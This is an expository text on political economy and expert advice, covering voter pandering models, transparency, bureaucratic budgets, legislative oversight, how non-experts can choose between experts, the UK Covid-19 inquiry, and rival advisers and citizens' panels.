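If voters can't see a policy's results before the election, a politician who cares most about staying in office makes the popular choice and then, once re-elected, does what she likes. Her first term works like a referendum and her second like rule by an unelected judge, so the two terms together can't serve voters better than the better of those two systems would alone. The election doesn't help voters remove bad officials either, because good and bad officials behave alike before it. A politician who cares most about her legacy does what she believes in from the start. Voters replace her if she makes the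 unpopular choice, which removes bad officials more often than good ones.

If the results of a decision are likely to arrive before the election, even officials who disagree with voters make the right first decision, because they want to please voters who will know more by election day. If officials value staying in office twice as much as getting their way now, they cannot all pander once the chance of timely results exceeds 25 percent, and they all make the right first decision once it exceeds 50 percent. But voters then learn nothing about which officials will still serve them after the election.

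Maskin and Tirole conclude that technical decisions whose results appear slowly are often best left to judges or appointed officials. Elected politicians are better suited to decisions such as whether to go to war, because a politician is more likely to put her legacy first when the stakes are high. Kennedy's remark about Vietnam suggests that politicians can sometimes put staying in office first even then.

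The model also predicts that elected officials will spend too little on finding out what works and too much on polls, because a politician who intends to do the popular thing only needs to know what is popular. Maskin and Tirole admit that this prediction may exaggerate the case against elections, since it assumes that public opinion doesn't help identify the right policy.

Research shows that household electricity is cheaper in American states that elect their utility regulators. Elections seem to change how regulators behave, but it is less clear whether customers benefit. Low prices could mean that regulators are being tough on power companies or that they are putting off repairs.

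### Candidates who exaggerate what they know

In both models, one official chooses between two policies. In a campaign, two candidates compete and can promise almost any amount. In *Information Revelation in Constant-Sum Games* (2012, revised August 2026), Kartik, Squintani and Tinn find that such candidates may overreact to their information instead of hiding it.

In a hypothetical election, two candidates each promise a change in a state's fire budget. Voters' best guess is that no change is needed. Each candidate has a private study that is about as reliable as that guess. A candidate who hasn't seen the other's study should give his own study and the voters' guess equal weight, and so promise half the change his study recommends. If one study recommends an extra $60 million and the other an extra $30 million, honest candidates would promise increases of $30 million and $15 million.

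Voters can work out from these promises what the studies found. They now have three equally reliable figures, zero, $30 million and $60 million, which average $30 million, so they elect the candidate who promised that amount. Two studies that point the same way justify a bolder policy than either does alone, so when both candidates are honest, the bolder one tends to win. Both therefore have a reason to promise more than their own studies justify.

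Candidates gain nothing from exaggerating further when each promises two-thirds of what his study recommends, as if his rival's study had found the same thing. The promises are then $40 million and $20 million. Voters' best estimate is still $30 million, halfway between the promises, so they have no reason to prefer either candidate.

This leaves voters worse off than they could be. If the average squared error is 100 when both candidates ignore their studies, it is about 56 when both exaggerate. It would be 50 if voters always elected the same candidate and he used his study honestly, and 33 if the winner could use both studies. Kartik and colleagues prove that, under fairly general conditions, even with two informed candidates, voters can't do better in equilibrium than they would with one candidate's information used well.

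A little pandering would help here, because when honest candidates compete, the winner is usually the one whose study had the more extreme result. His promise would be better if it were slightly closer to what voters believed at the start. But a candidate who moderated his promise would be more likely to lose.

The result assumes that candidates care only about winning, must keep their promises and know everything that voters know. In earlier models where candidates could choose between only two policies, they pandered because they had no room to exaggerate. The theory is also hard to test because researchers rarely know which policy a candidate's private information justified.

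### Watching the decision instead of the result

*The Wrong Kind of Transparency* (Prat, 2005) shows how letting voters see a politician's decision can make that decision worse, even if letting them see its results keeps the politician honest.

His numerical example would fit a trade minister facing a threat from a foreign government that has an even chance of being a bluff. She should stand firm if it is a bluff and give way if it is real. Half of all ministers are able. An able minister always recognises a bluff, but does no better than chance when the threat is real. Other ministers do no better than chance in either case. A minister doesn't know which kind she is, but she wants voters to think she is able.

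If the talks are secret and voters learn only whether the deal was right for the country, the minister does best to follow her own judgment. Ministers are then right in five cases out of eight. If voters can also see whether she stood firm, she will always stand firm. Giving way to a bluff would prove that she isn't able, because able ministers always recognize a bluff. Standing firm against a real threat doesn't harm her reputation, because able ministers make that mistake as often as anyone else. Since every minister stands firm, ministers are right only half the time, and voters can no longer tell which ones are able.

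The harm arises because able ministers do better than others in only one kind of case. If they also recognised a real threat at least three times in four, voters could watch the talks without distorting ministers' decisions, and watching would help voters judge them.

Prat recommends keeping an action secret until people can observe its consequences. Sweden, which has the oldest freedom of information law, comes close to this by releasing the working papers behind a decision only once the government has carried it out. But the officials in Prat's model care only about looking competent, whereas a minister with a private interest in a bad deal would welcome secrecy. Some results also take decades to appear.

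### Better-informed voters, different politicians

*Is Voter Competence Good for Voters?* (Ashworth and Bueno de Mesquita, 2014) shows that better-informed voters can also end up worse off even when politicians don't pander. In its model, voters choose between moderate politicians, who share their aims, and extremists, who don't.

Suppose voters want a school budget of $100 million and an extremist politician wants $140 million. If voters can't see the budget and so judge her only by how well off they feel, she might compromise on $120 million, which gets her part of what she wants and leaves her a fair chance of re-election. Once voters can see the budget, $120 million reveals that she is an extremist just as $140 million would. She then has to choose $100 million, as a moderate would, or give up on re-election and spend the $140 million she wants.

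If she doesn't care much about re-election, she spends $140 million, so informing voters has made her budget worse, though they now know to remove her. If she cares a lot, she spends the $100 million they want, but they can't tell her from a real moderate. They may re-elect her and get a $140 million budget in her last term. Whether voters gain overall depends on how much she wants to stay in office and how much they care about the future.

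Being more rational doesn't always help voters either. A rational voter re-elects an incumbent she expects to do better than the challenger next term, even if a threat to remove him would have made him behave better earlier. A voter who irrationally stuck to that threat could get better policies. In the model, voters usually benefit from being at least somewhat irrational.

Ashworth and Bueno de Mesquita argue that evidence about voters can't settle how well a democracy works, because politicians adapt to the voters they have. Bartels's comparison of actual and fully informed voting, for example, took the candidates and their policies as given, but the parties might have offered different candidates or policies if voters had known more. Ashworth and Bueno de Mesquita don't claim that real democracies would work better with more ignorant voters.

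### How much politicians pander

In *Myopic Voters and Natural Disaster Policy* (2009), Andrew Healy and Neil Malhotra compared federal disaster spending in American counties with presidential election results. Voters rewarded the president's party for relief after a disaster but not for spending on preparation, such as strengthening buildings against floods. Yet Healy and Malhotra estimated that each dollar spent on preparation avoided about $15 of later damage.

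The theory predicts this when results are slow to appear. Voters see a relief cheque within weeks, while a strengthened building may not face a flood until another president is in office, and even then voters can't see the damage it prevents. The $15 estimate is much less certain than the difference in how voters responded, because a few enormous disasters account for much of the damage in any such study, and the next dollar spent might save less than the average one. We also can't tell from the election results whether presidents neglected preparation in order to win votes or had never given it much thought.

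Lawrence Jacobs and Robert Shapiro came to almost the opposite view in *Politicians Don't Pander* (2000). They interviewed officials and studied White House records on President Clinton's attempt to reform health care in 1993 and 1994. Clinton and his advisers based the plan's main features on their own goals and used polls mostly to find appealing words for it. Jacobs and Shapiro argue that politicians generally use polls more to choose their words than their policies. They also argue that politicians had become less responsive to public opinion, and Alan Monroe's research supports this. He found that American policy matched majority opinion on 55 percent of issues between 1980 and 1993, down from 63 percent between 1960 and 1979.

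The two studies looked at very different decisions. Presidents hope to be remembered for achievements like health reform, but few expect to be remembered for making buildings stronger before a disaster. Clinton also thought he could win the public over on health reform. Under Maskin and Tirole's model, we would expect more pandering on disaster preparation than on health reform. Jacobs and Shapiro themselves found that politicians pay more attention to public opinion as elections approach.

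Healy and Malhotra provide better evidence that voters' habits can push policy in a harmful direction, while Jacobs and Shapiro better explain how politicians use polls when they already have a goal. But Jacobs and Shapiro's method probably misses some pandering. Officials have little reason to admit it in an interview, and a politician who drops a good idea because it polls badly may never put it in a bill for researchers to study.

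## How ministers and legislatures oversee experts

Politicians depend on officials who know more than they do, but they have powers over those officials that voters lack. Ministers can question officials in private, overrule them and often replace them.

### The amateur and the official

The German sociologist Max Weber wrote in *Economy and Society* (1922) that a political master facing trained officials is like a dilettante facing an expert. He thought this applied equally to kings and parliaments. According to Weber, when Frederick the Great of Prussia issued decrees to abolish serfdom, his officials ignored them as the passing ideas of an amateur.

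*Parliament and Government in Germany* (Weber, 1918) traces officials' power to their technical training, which creates an expertise gap, and to the facts they learn by running the administration. They can maintain this information gap by calling the facts official secrets. Weber wanted parliamentary committees to be able to demand files and to cross-examine experts under oath with the department's officials in the room. This works well when officials withhold files, but a committee member who can't follow an engineer's calculation still needs another engineer to tell him what to ask.

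In *Bureaucracy and Representative Government* (1971), the economist William Niskanen assumed that officials would use their advantage to get larger budgets, because pay, prestige and promotion tend to come with them. Suppose a food-safety agency pays $100,000 for each inspector. Legislators value the first inspector at $180,000 and each further one at $400 less than the one before. They would do best with 200 inspectors, who are worth $28 million to them and cost $20 million. But only the agency knows what inspection costs, and it offers them 400 inspectors for $40 million or none at all. Those 400 are worth about $40 million to the legislators, so they have no reason to refuse but gain almost nothing. The agency gets twice as many inspectors as the legislators would have chosen, just as the school board in Romer and Rosenthal's model got twice what the median voter wanted when the fallback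 was zero.

In Niskanen's model, legislators can only accept or refuse the agency's offer. Gary Miller and Terry Moe objected in *Bureaucrats, Legislators, and the Size of Government* (1983) that real committees can ask for a price first and then decide how much to buy. If the food-safety agency has to name a price per inspector, it no longer gains by exaggerating. At $100,000 each, legislators fund 200 inspectors and the agency gets $20 million. If it claims each costs $140,000, they fund 100 and it gets $14 million.

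Patrick Dunleavy argued in *Democracy, Bureaucracy and Public Choice* (1991) that senior officials gain little from a budget that mostly pays for benefits or front-line staff, and would rather do interesting policy work in a small office close to the minister. This helps explain why senior British officials went along with a 1988 reform that moved much of the civil service out of their departments into separate agencies. Niskanen later decided that officials want spare money they can use as they like, which would make an agency wasteful more often than too large. His original model is most useful as a warning about any agency that is the only source of figures on its own costs and also writes the only proposal.

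### Choosing an adviser who shares one's aims

A minister can reduce the conflict of interest by appointing someone who shares her goals. Suppose the legislators in the flood-barrier example replace their director, who always wanted $15 million too much, with someone who wants only $3 million too much. The new director can credibly tell them which of seven ranges the cost falls in, instead of which of three, and the legislators' typical error falls from about $38 million to about $17 million.

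Officials chosen because they share a minister's aims may know less than career officials. David Lewis's *Testing Pendleton's Premise* (2007) found that American federal programmes run by political appointees scored lower on the Bush administration's own performance grades than those run by career officials. Some of the difference may have arisen because presidents sent appointees to programmes that were already in trouble.

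Advisers who agree with the decision-maker can also put less effort into finding evidence. Yeon-Koo Che and Navin Kartik showed in *Opinions as Incentives* (2009) that an adviser who initially disagrees with the decision-maker has more reason to look for evidence, because he expects it to persuade her, but also more reason to hide evidence that doesn't. And when ministers and advisers share a mistaken belief, as they did before the Iraq dossier, nobody may think to test it.

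Even advisers who weren't chosen for loyalty adapt to the minister. *Bureaucracies and policy ideas* (Bach, 2021) reviews research showing that officials often have considerable freedom to define a problem and work out the options, but anticipate what politicians will want as they do so. A minister may therefore never see an option that her officials assumed she would reject.

### Limiting what officials may decide

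Legislators can instead let the official decide but limit his choices. If they give the flood director full control of the budget, he overspends by $15 million every time, but this error is much smaller than the one they typically make when they listen to him and decide themselves. Wouter Dessein proved in *Authority and Communication in Organizations* (2002) that, in a case like this, handing over the decision is better than deciding after hearing the adviser whenever his bias is small enough for his advice to convey any information.

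A ceiling helps a little more. When every amount is equally likely to be the right one, the best ceiling is

ceiling = largest amount that could be needed − official's bias

For the flood director this ceiling is $285 million, and it lowers the typical error to about $14.5 million. A ceiling matters much more when the official's aims are further from the legislators'. If the director wants $75 million more than the legislators want, he can't tell them anything they should believe, and their typical error when they decide alone is $87 million. Letting him decide with a ceiling of $225 million lowers the error to about $61 million.

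For *Delegating Powers* (1999), David Epstein and Sharyn O'Halloran examined about 250 major American laws passed after the Second World War. They counted the provisions in each law that left decisions to the executive and the restrictions Congress attached, such as spending limits, deadlines and rights of appeal. Congress gave the executive less discretion when the president came from the other party. It allowed more discretion in complicated fields such as defence than in taxation, where members want to decide who benefits. The measure is rough because a minor provision counts as much as one that hands over an entire programme.

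Limits on discretion cause the most trouble when the need is greatest. If the barrier really costs $300 million, a director with a $225 million spending limit can't build it until legislators change the law, even if he proves his case.

### Making officials show their reasons

Legislators often don't know what limits to set on an agency's decisions. Mathew McCubbins, Roger Noll and Barry Weingast argued in *Administrative Procedures as Instruments of Political Control* (1987) that legislators can instead regulate how the agency makes those decisions. Under the Administrative Procedure Act of 1946, an American agency that wants to make a rule must generally publish its proposal, invite comments and explain its final choice. The agency therefore can't surprise Congress with a finished policy. Firms and campaign groups that stand to lose from the rule also learn about it early, and they have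 a strong incentive to tell legislators what the agency left out.

Legislators can also decide who bears the burden of proof. An American drug company must show that a new drug is safe and effective before selling it. Under a 1976 law on toxic substances, the Environmental Protection Agency had to show that a chemical already in use posed an unreasonable risk in order to restrict it. The agency spent ten years on its case against asbestos and banned most uses in 1989, but a court overturned most of the ban in 1991. The burden of proof strongly influenced which drugs and chemicals could be sold. Legislators could set it without knowing anything about a particular drug or chemical.

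Procedures that require agencies to invite comments on proposed rules and publish their reasons work best for people who have the staff to use them. Jason Webb Yackee and Susan Webb Yackee found in *A Bias Towards Business?* (2006) that American agencies changed their proposed rules more in response to comments from business than to other comments. Businesses may have sent better evidence, partly because they can pay for it. Publishing reasons also does little to close an expertise gap.

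### Waiting for complaints

McCubbins and Thomas Schwartz argued in *Congressional Oversight Overlooked* (1984) that Congress supervises agencies mostly through *fire-alarm oversight*, which means giving affected people ways to complain and stepping in when someone does. They contrasted this with *police-patrol oversight*, which means regularly checking a sample of an agency's work whether or not anyone has complained. Many political scientists in the early 1980s saw that members spent little time on such checks and thought Congress was neglecting its duty to supervise agencies. Legislators prefer fire alarms because this method saves time and because a member who solves a constituent's problem gets the credit.

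Whether random inspections or complaints find more mistakes depends on the kind of mistake. Suppose a benefits agency makes 1,000 decisions a year and inspectors check 50 at random. If one decision wrongly leaves a family with no income, the inspectors have only a 5 percent chance of checking it, but the family will notice at once. If a software error slightly underpays 100 people, perhaps none of them will notice, but the inspectors have a better than 99 percent chance of checking at least one of those cases.

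People who notice something wrong may not be able to prove it. In April 2014, the city of Flint, Michigan, began taking its drinking water from a local river. Residents soon complained about the colour and smell, but officials told them the water was safe. Residents couldn't see or smell the lead that was dissolving from old pipes. Officials acted only after experts from outside the government produced evidence. Engineers from Virginia Tech measured lead in the tap water, and a local paediatrician found raised lead levels in children's blood. The state accepted that there was a problem in the autumn of 2015, more than a year after residents first complained.

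### Experts who work for the legislature

Congress once employed its own experts for this purpose. In 1972 it created the Office of Technology Assessment, overseen by a board of six senators and six representatives, divided equally between the parties. The office's staff, about 140 people in its last years, reviewed the evidence on technical questions with outside panels and set out options without recommending one. They published about 750 reports. A 1983 report found little evidence that lie detectors worked for screening employees, and in 1988 Congress banned most private employers from using them that way. A 1988 report warned that the software for President Reagan's proposed missile defence system might fail catastrophically when first used in war.

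Republicans won control of both chambers in 1994 after promising to cut the cost of government, including Congress itself. They stopped funding the Office of Technology Assessment, which cost about $22 million a year, and it closed in September 1995. Critics said its reports often took too long to help with a bill and that other bodies could do the same work. Some Republicans also still resented its doubts about missile defence.

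Bruce Bimber argued in *The Politics of Expertise in Congress* (1996) that the Office of Technology Assessment had become carefully neutral because it needed support from both parties. Its neutrality also meant that few members depended on it enough to fight for it when Congress closed it in 1995. The House cut its committee staff by about a third that year, leaving legislators with fewer staff to question what agencies and lobbyists told them. Nobody has been able to measure how many decisions suffered. Congress evidently felt some loss, since it encouraged the Government Accountability Office, which audits federal agencies for Congress, to set up a larger technology team in 2019.

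### What information does to politicians' decisions

All these tools are based on the assumption that officials can change decisions by choosing what to tell politicians. Blom-Hansen, Baekgaard and Serritzlew (2021), in *How bureaucrats shape political decisions*, tested this with survey experiments on politicians and officials in five political systems. They reasoned that information gives officials influence only if officials are willing to use it that way, politicians rely on it, and it affects what politicians choose, and they found evidence for all three. Experiments were useful because officials may not admit to steering their ministers when asked directly. But the experiments can't show how often officials do this at work, or whether decisions are worse as a result.

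Officials can influence ministers without lying. In *Information and trust in political-administrative systems*, Bækgaard, Blom-Hansen and colleagues designed tests of several ways they might do this. An official could report that 10 percent of patients were dissatisfied rather than that 90 percent were satisfied, draw attention to some relevant facts and not others, or take figures from a source whose politics the minister likes.

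Politicians can also resist clear information. *The role of evidence in politics*, by Baekgaard, reports experiments in which 954 Danish politicians tended to misread evidence that contradicted their existing attitudes. Giving them more evidence made those attitudes matter more, although the researchers had expected the opposite.

*How Research Affects Policy* (Hjort, Moreira and colleagues, 2021) provides the most direct evidence that research can change policy. It reports two experiments with local governments in Brazil. In one, 764 officials, most of them mayors, estimated how much a programme for young children would raise test scores in their own town. They could then give up tickets in a lottery for a trip to the United States to learn what a real study had found, and they offered tickets worth about $36 on average. Those who saw a result moved their estimates about a third of the way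 towards it on average, though about a quarter didn't change theirs.

The Brazilian officials gave larger studies more weight, but not nearly enough. A Colombian study was almost 11 times as large as a Jamaican one, so a careful statistician would have given it about 11 times the weight relative to her prior beliefs. The officials gave it 1.8 times the weight. Unlike the Danish politicians, they showed no tendency to discount results they disagreed with. This may be because the Danish experiments touched on attitudes that politicians already held, while probably few of the Brazilians had much at stake in the exact effect of a preschool programme.

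The other experiment measured what mayors did. At a convention in 2016, Hjort and colleagues randomly invited 881 of 1,818 mayors to a 45-minute session about research on letters reminding people to pay their taxes, and 37.9 percent of those invited came. Between 15 and 24 months later, interviewers who didn't know which mayors had been invited telephoned the towns. About 32 percent of towns whose mayors had not been invited used such reminders, and attending the session raised the figure by an estimated 10.3 percentage points. Tax officials reported about the same increase as the mayors did, so the mayors were probably not just trying to please the researchers.

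The estimate is imprecise, with a standard error of 5.3 points, and narrowly misses the usual threshold for statistical significance. The session may also have worked by reminding mayors that such letters exist, regardless of the research findings. But the experiment suggests that some mayors had failed to adopt a cheap and useful policy simply because nobody had told them about it. A 45-minute session went some way towards closing that information gap, but a mayor would need far more than a good presentation to decide whether a dam is safe.

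### How a novice can choose between experts

The philosopher Alvin Goldman considered what someone in that mayor's position could do if two experts disagreed. In *Experts: Which Ones Should You Trust?* (2001), he listed five kinds of evidence that a novice could use:

- the arguments the experts give, including how well each answers the other
- whether other experts agree with one of them
- what people who assess experts think of them, including their degrees and other credentials
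- signs that an expert has an interest in the answer or a bias
- each expert's past record

A novice who can't follow the arguments may still notice that one expert answers every objection while the other avoids them. Goldman warns that a skilled debater can give this impression without being right. He has more confidence in experts' track records, because anyone can check some technical predictions. For example, someone who can't calculate the date of an eclipse can still see whether it happens on the day an expert predicted.

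Agreement among experts is good evidence only if they reached their views at least partly independently. Suppose a mayor thinks a dam is equally likely to be safe or unsafe, and an engineer who is right 80 percent of the time says it is safe. The chance that it is safe is now 80 percent. If a second, equally reliable engineer examines the dam separately and agrees, the chance rises to 94 percent. But if the second engineer always repeats what the first one says, it stays at 80 percent, however many other engineers do the same.

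In *Democracy, Public Policy, and Lay Assessments of Scientific Testimony* (2011), Elizabeth Anderson turned similar ideas into a method for citizens. A citizen first asks how qualified a speaker is, on a scale from laypeople to leading researchers in the exact field. She then looks for signs of dishonesty, such as a conflict of interest or a habit of misquoting opponents, and for signs that the speaker avoids criticism from other scientists, such as repeating claims they have refuted. If the qualified and trustworthy experts largely agree, she should accept their view. Anderson applied this method to climate change and argued that anyone with a high-school education and internet access could do the same.

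Checking experts' qualifications, interests and track record, or looking for disagreement among them, would have misled a health minister who asked in the 1970s whether babies should sleep on their fronts. Textbooks had recommended it since the 1940s, partly because doctors feared that babies on their backs might choke on vomit. Paediatricians were well qualified, had nothing to gain from the advice and had an excellent record against childhood disease. There was hardly any disagreement among them.

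Experts who advised parents to put babies to sleep on their fronts were wrong. In *Infant sleeping position and the sudden infant death syndrome* (2005), Ruth Gilbert and her colleagues found that the studies available by 1970, taken together, already showed that babies who slept on their fronts had about three times the risk of sudden death of those who slept on their backs. They estimated that acting on this evidence then might have saved more than 10,000 babies in Britain. Deaths fell steeply after a national campaign in 1991 told parents to put babies on their backs.

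Goldman's point about independence is the part of either method most likely to have exposed the mistake. If the minister had asked several paediatricians how they knew, she might have learned that their view came from a textbook and that nobody had combined the studies. She didn't need medical training to ask, though she would have needed researchers to combine them. The case doesn't show that ministers should generally trust their own judgment over a medical consensus, since they would be wrong far more often.

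### British ministers and Covid-19

British ministers had to rely on scientists throughout the Covid-19 pandemic, mainly for advice from the Scientific Advisory Group for Emergencies (SAGE), which met 105 times between January 2020 and February 2022. Baroness Hallett, the former judge who chairs the public inquiry into the pandemic, praised the quality of the advice in *Modules 2, 2A, 2B, 2C* (2025) but found that ministers generally didn't challenge it directly. They questioned it mostly through the chief scientific adviser, Patrick Vallance, and the chief medical officer for England, Chris Whitty, who both chaired SAGE's meetings.

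Many ministers lacked the confidence to question technical material. Vallance wrote in his diary in July 2020 that the prime minister, Boris Johnson, had struggled with doubling times and "just couldn't get it". Whitty told the UK Covid-19 Inquiry (2023) that, early in the pandemic, many people in Downing Street hadn't understood what exponential growth would mean. If infections double every three and a half days, they quadruple in a week. A minister who doesn't understand this can hear a correct forecast and still think there is time to wait.

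SAGE's minutes gave ministers a single agreed view and left out minority opinions. Mark Woolhouse, an epidemiologist who advised one of its sub-groups, thought this steered policy towards a narrow set of options. Jonathan Van-Tam, one of Whitty's deputies, replied that a prime minister given several opinions would ask which one to listen to and end up relying on one person. Hallett mostly sided with Van-Tam but recommended that minutes state how confident the scientists are and why they are uncertain. This would help a minister apply Goldman's test, because agreement within the group could reflect either strong evidence or a hurried compromise.

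Ministers also failed to say clearly what they wanted to achieve, which affected the advice they got. John Edmunds, one of the modellers, told the Inquiry that his group had been slow to study lockdowns in detail because it wasn't clear that such radical measures were politically acceptable. This is the anticipation that Bach describes, with modellers guessing what ministers would accept while ministers waited for scientists to tell them what was needed.

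The UK Covid-19 Inquiry's *Module 2 Report ‘In Brief’ summary* concludes that the first lockdown should have come a week earlier, and that this would have meant about 23,000 fewer deaths in England by July 2020. That figure comes from a model, and Hallett notes that such models usually assume people change their behaviour only when the rules change, so the true figure could be quite different. Listening more closely to the scientists would not necessarily have brought the lockdown forward. According to the Institute for Government, a British think tank, the Inquiry also found that scientists, including Vallance, had been wrong to advise against early lockdowns.

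Johnson sought other opinions at a meeting on 20 September 2020 with scientists, including Sweden's state epidemiologist, who disagreed with the official advice. The Treasury was meanwhile briefing the chancellor against a short "circuit breaker" lockdown, which it described as "catastrophic" for the economy. Its paper didn't estimate how the economy would fare without one as infections kept rising. Johnson didn't need to understand epidemiology to ask for that estimate. The government imposed weaker restrictions, and the Inquiry found that a circuit breaker might have shortened or prevented the national lockdown in November.

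Ministers then made the opposite mistake by justifying the November lockdown with scientists' scenarios of how bad things could realistically get if the government did nothing more. Many people took these for predictions, and when the worst didn't happen, newspapers and politicians attacked the modellers for getting it wrong.

In public, ministers said they were "following the science". Some version of the phrase came up at 15 of the 30 government press conferences between 17 March and 17 April 2020. Hallett found that the phrase hid ministers' responsibility for their own decisions, which also depended on the economy and what the public would accept. Voters who disliked a decision couldn't easily tell whether to blame the scientists' advice or the ministers' judgment.

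Voters couldn't read SAGE's advice at first, because the government didn't publish the group's minutes until 29 May 2020, more than four months after it first met. Vallance later said the government should have published them from the beginning. A submission to the UK Covid-19 Inquiry (2024) argues that publication is the best protection against groupthink, because it lets other scientists point out mistakes. Whitty agreed that publication should be normal but worried about naming the scientists, many of whom had suffered abuse. Hallett recommends publishing economic advice as well, unless there is a good reason not to, since voters who saw only the scientific papers could think that nothing else had influenced decisions.

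In Northern Ireland, almost all the scientific advice reached ministers through the health department. Arlene Foster, then first minister, told the Inquiry that elected ministers should have had better access to the minutes and to the reasons for dissenting views. Hallett agreed that politicians should be willing to examine this material, but she found no evidence that ministers there had ever asked for it.

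## Rival advisers and citizens' panels

A voter can usually hear from an engineer's opponents, even though she can't question the engineer under oath as a parliamentary committee can. Election campaigns and jury trials both rely on each side to mention anything important that the other leaves out.

### Rivals who can prove what they say

In *Relying on the Information of Interested Parties*, Milgrom and Roberts (1986) worked out when this idea holds. In their model, advisers can withhold facts but can't fake them.

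Suppose a fisheries minister has to decide how many boats to license, and the right number given all the evidence is 60. The fishing industry always wants more boats, a conservation group always wants fewer, and both have every survey of fish stocks. The minister believes the surveys she is shown and never asks why they were chosen. If she were about to license 80 boats, the conservation group would do better to show her all the surveys, which would bring her down to 60. If she were about to license 40, the industry would do the same to bring her up to 60. So she licenses 60, even though she is naive and both her advisers are biased. Gentzkow and Kamenica argue that all the evidence is disclosed if, whatever the truth is, somebody wants it known.

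A more careful minister who knew which surveys existed and what the industry wanted might not need the conservation group. She would assume that a missing survey contained bad news for the industry, just as voters can treat an unpublished tax return as a sign that something is wrong. Rival advisers are therefore most useful to decision-makers who know too little to draw that inference.

But Milgrom and Roberts find that competition generally isn't enough for such a decider unless the rivals' interests are sufficiently opposed. If the industry and the conservation group both receive grants from the ministry, neither will tell the minister that the grants are a waste of money. The advisers must also know the facts and be unable to misstate them. Vaccari (2023) similarly notes that a decider can rely on two opposed advisers when they are well informed and have too much to lose by misreporting.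 The minister must also be able to understand the surveys she receives, so the argument applies much better to an information gap than to an expertise gap.

### Rivals who can lie

Boudreau and McCubbins tested what happens when rivals can say anything they like. They gave 144 students the same kind of maths problems that Boudreau had used with single endorsers. Before each problem, two students saw the correct answer and each recommended one of the two options. One, the ally, earned 50 cents for every listener who got the problem right, and the other, the opponent, earned the same for every listener who got it wrong. Listeners knew that the two had opposite interests but not which was which.

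In theory, this should not help the listeners. If the ally always told the truth and the opponent always lied, the two would always disagree, and listeners might as well guess. If the opponent told the truth too, listeners would follow their shared advice and the opponent would lose money. Agreement proves nothing in the model anyway, because both speakers could be lying. So listeners should ignore them and work out the problem themselves, and the speakers then have no particular reason to tell the truth.

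The table compares listeners' average earnings per problem with those of students who solved the same problems alone. A perfect result is 50 cents.

| Condition | Ally told the truth | Opponent told the truth | Earnings with two speakers | Earnings alone |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Competition only | 10 of 12 times | 3 of 12 times | $0.19 | $0.13 |
| $15 penalty for lying | 12 of 12 times | 11 of 12 times | $0.43 | $0.11 |
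| Certain verification | 12 of 12 times | 12 of 12 times | $0.50 | $0.13 |

With competition alone, the six-cent difference was not statistically significant. The $15 penalty worked as it had with single endorsers, because it cost the opponent more than he could gain by lying. When verification was certain, every listener got every problem right.

A later article, *Nothing But the Truth?* (Boudreau and McCubbins 2008), compared more conditions, controlled for problem difficulty, and found somewhat better results for competition. Competition improved listeners' decisions even without a penalty or verification. The gain came from cases where both speakers told the truth. Listeners seem to have assumed that two rivals who agree must be right.

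Trusting rival advisers when they agree is a reasonable rule, but not a very strong one. In the first experiment, allies told the truth 10 times in 12 and opponents 3 times in 12. If their choices were independent, the two would agree in a third of cases, and their shared advice would be right in only five out of eight of those. An opponent who realised that listeners trusted agreement would also stop agreeing when the ally told the truth.

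Listeners did better when the speakers exchanged reasons than when they gave rival answers without reasons, even though the speakers who exchanged reasons never agreed on the answer and were no more honest. Someone who can't solve a problem may still be able to tell which of two explanations makes sense.

Boudreau and McCubbins (2009), in *Competition in the Courtroom*, examined weaker and stronger students separately. When rival speakers gave only their answers, the weaker students did worse than the stronger ones, but they caught up when the speakers gave reasons or faced penalties or verification. Even with reasons, students did significantly worse on hard problems than on easy ones.

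Research on juries suggests that reasons help less when listeners can't follow them. Kovera, in *Expert Evidence*, reviews studies of what happens when one side's expert relies on badly designed research and the other side's expert points out the flaws. Jurors who hear the criticism tend to become more sceptical of expert evidence in general, rather than better at telling good research from bad. A politician who wants voters to ignore a sound study may therefore only need to find an expert who will attack it.

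### When the whole truth hurts a majority

Rivals can also compete over which evidence to produce. In *Competing Persuaders in Zero-Sum Games*, Ravindran and Cui (2022) extend the story of the prosecutor and the judge by letting an opponent commission his own tests. They find that the two sides together usually reveal everything.

The prosecutor's best investigation left the judge exactly 50 percent sure of guilt in some cases, and she convicted in all of them. A defence lawyer would want her to learn the truth about those defendants, because she would then acquit half of them. If she were only 40 percent sure and acquitted everyone, the prosecutor would want the same, because he would then win 40 percent of the cases. Whenever the judge is left in doubt, one side would do better if she learned the truth.

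Whether competition between advisers informs the decider depends on what tests each side can run. It generally still does when two lobbies can choose only the size of a standard medical trial, provided each can make its trial as large as it likes. But Ravindran and Cui show that if both sides have only a few crude tests to choose from, competition can leave the decider with less information than either side would have provided alone.

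Even complete information can leave most voters worse off. Take a town with three districts of equal size, North, South and East. One candidate for mayor, Adams, would build a bypass, and her opponent, Brown, would not. The bypass would be equally likely to run through North or South. Each household in the district it crosses would lose £3,000, and every other household would gain £1,000 from quicker journeys.

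If nobody knows the route, households in North and South each expect to lose £1,000 on average, so they elect Brown. If Adams publishes a survey that settles the route, the district that escapes the road joins East and elects her. Adams wins whichever route the survey favours, so households in North and South are £1,000 worse off on average than if nobody had known the route. Brown can foresee this but can't stop her from publishing.

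In the earlier hospital example, the politician needed a survey that gave voters only part of the truth. Here, voters are harmed by learning the whole truth, because it splits two districts that would otherwise have voted together. Ravindran and Cui note that this can't happen when all voters would want the same result once they knew the facts. Competition between persuaders then leaves everyone better off than they would be with no information.

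### Paying a few citizens to study the question

Rival advisers can't help people who don't listen to them. Boudreau and McCubbins cite an experiment by McCubbins and Daniel Rodriguez in which 97 percent of participants chose to receive information from others when it was free. Half did when it carried a small charge, and 4 percent did when the charge was larger. Most voters have to spend time getting information, and each has little chance of deciding the result.

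A citizens' panel gives a small group of people time, expert witnesses and a real say. The political scientist James Fishkin devised one version, the *deliberative poll*, in 1988. The organisers survey a random sample of the public and invite them to a meeting that usually lasts a weekend. Participants receive briefing papers that people from rival sides have checked, and meet in small groups with trained moderators. Each group agrees on questions for competing experts and politicians, who answer in front of everyone. Participants don't have to reach agreement, and at the end they answer the original survey again in private.

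Boudreau and McCubbins meant their first experiment to apply to deliberative polls, because experts there seldom face any penalty for misleading people. They suggested that strengthening the existing checs in courts and politics might be better. But participants usually know which side an expert is on. They also hear the experts' reasons, which helped even the weaker students in the later experiments.

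A *citizens' assembly* has more time and must produce a recommendation. Organisers draw its members by lot, adjusting the draw so that the group matches the population in characteristics such as age, sex and region. Members typically spend several weekends hearing evidence, then discuss the options and vote. In British Columbia, 160 citizens spent most of 2004 studying voting systems and recommended a new one. In the referendum that followed, 57.7 percent of voters supported it, just short of the 60 percent it needed.

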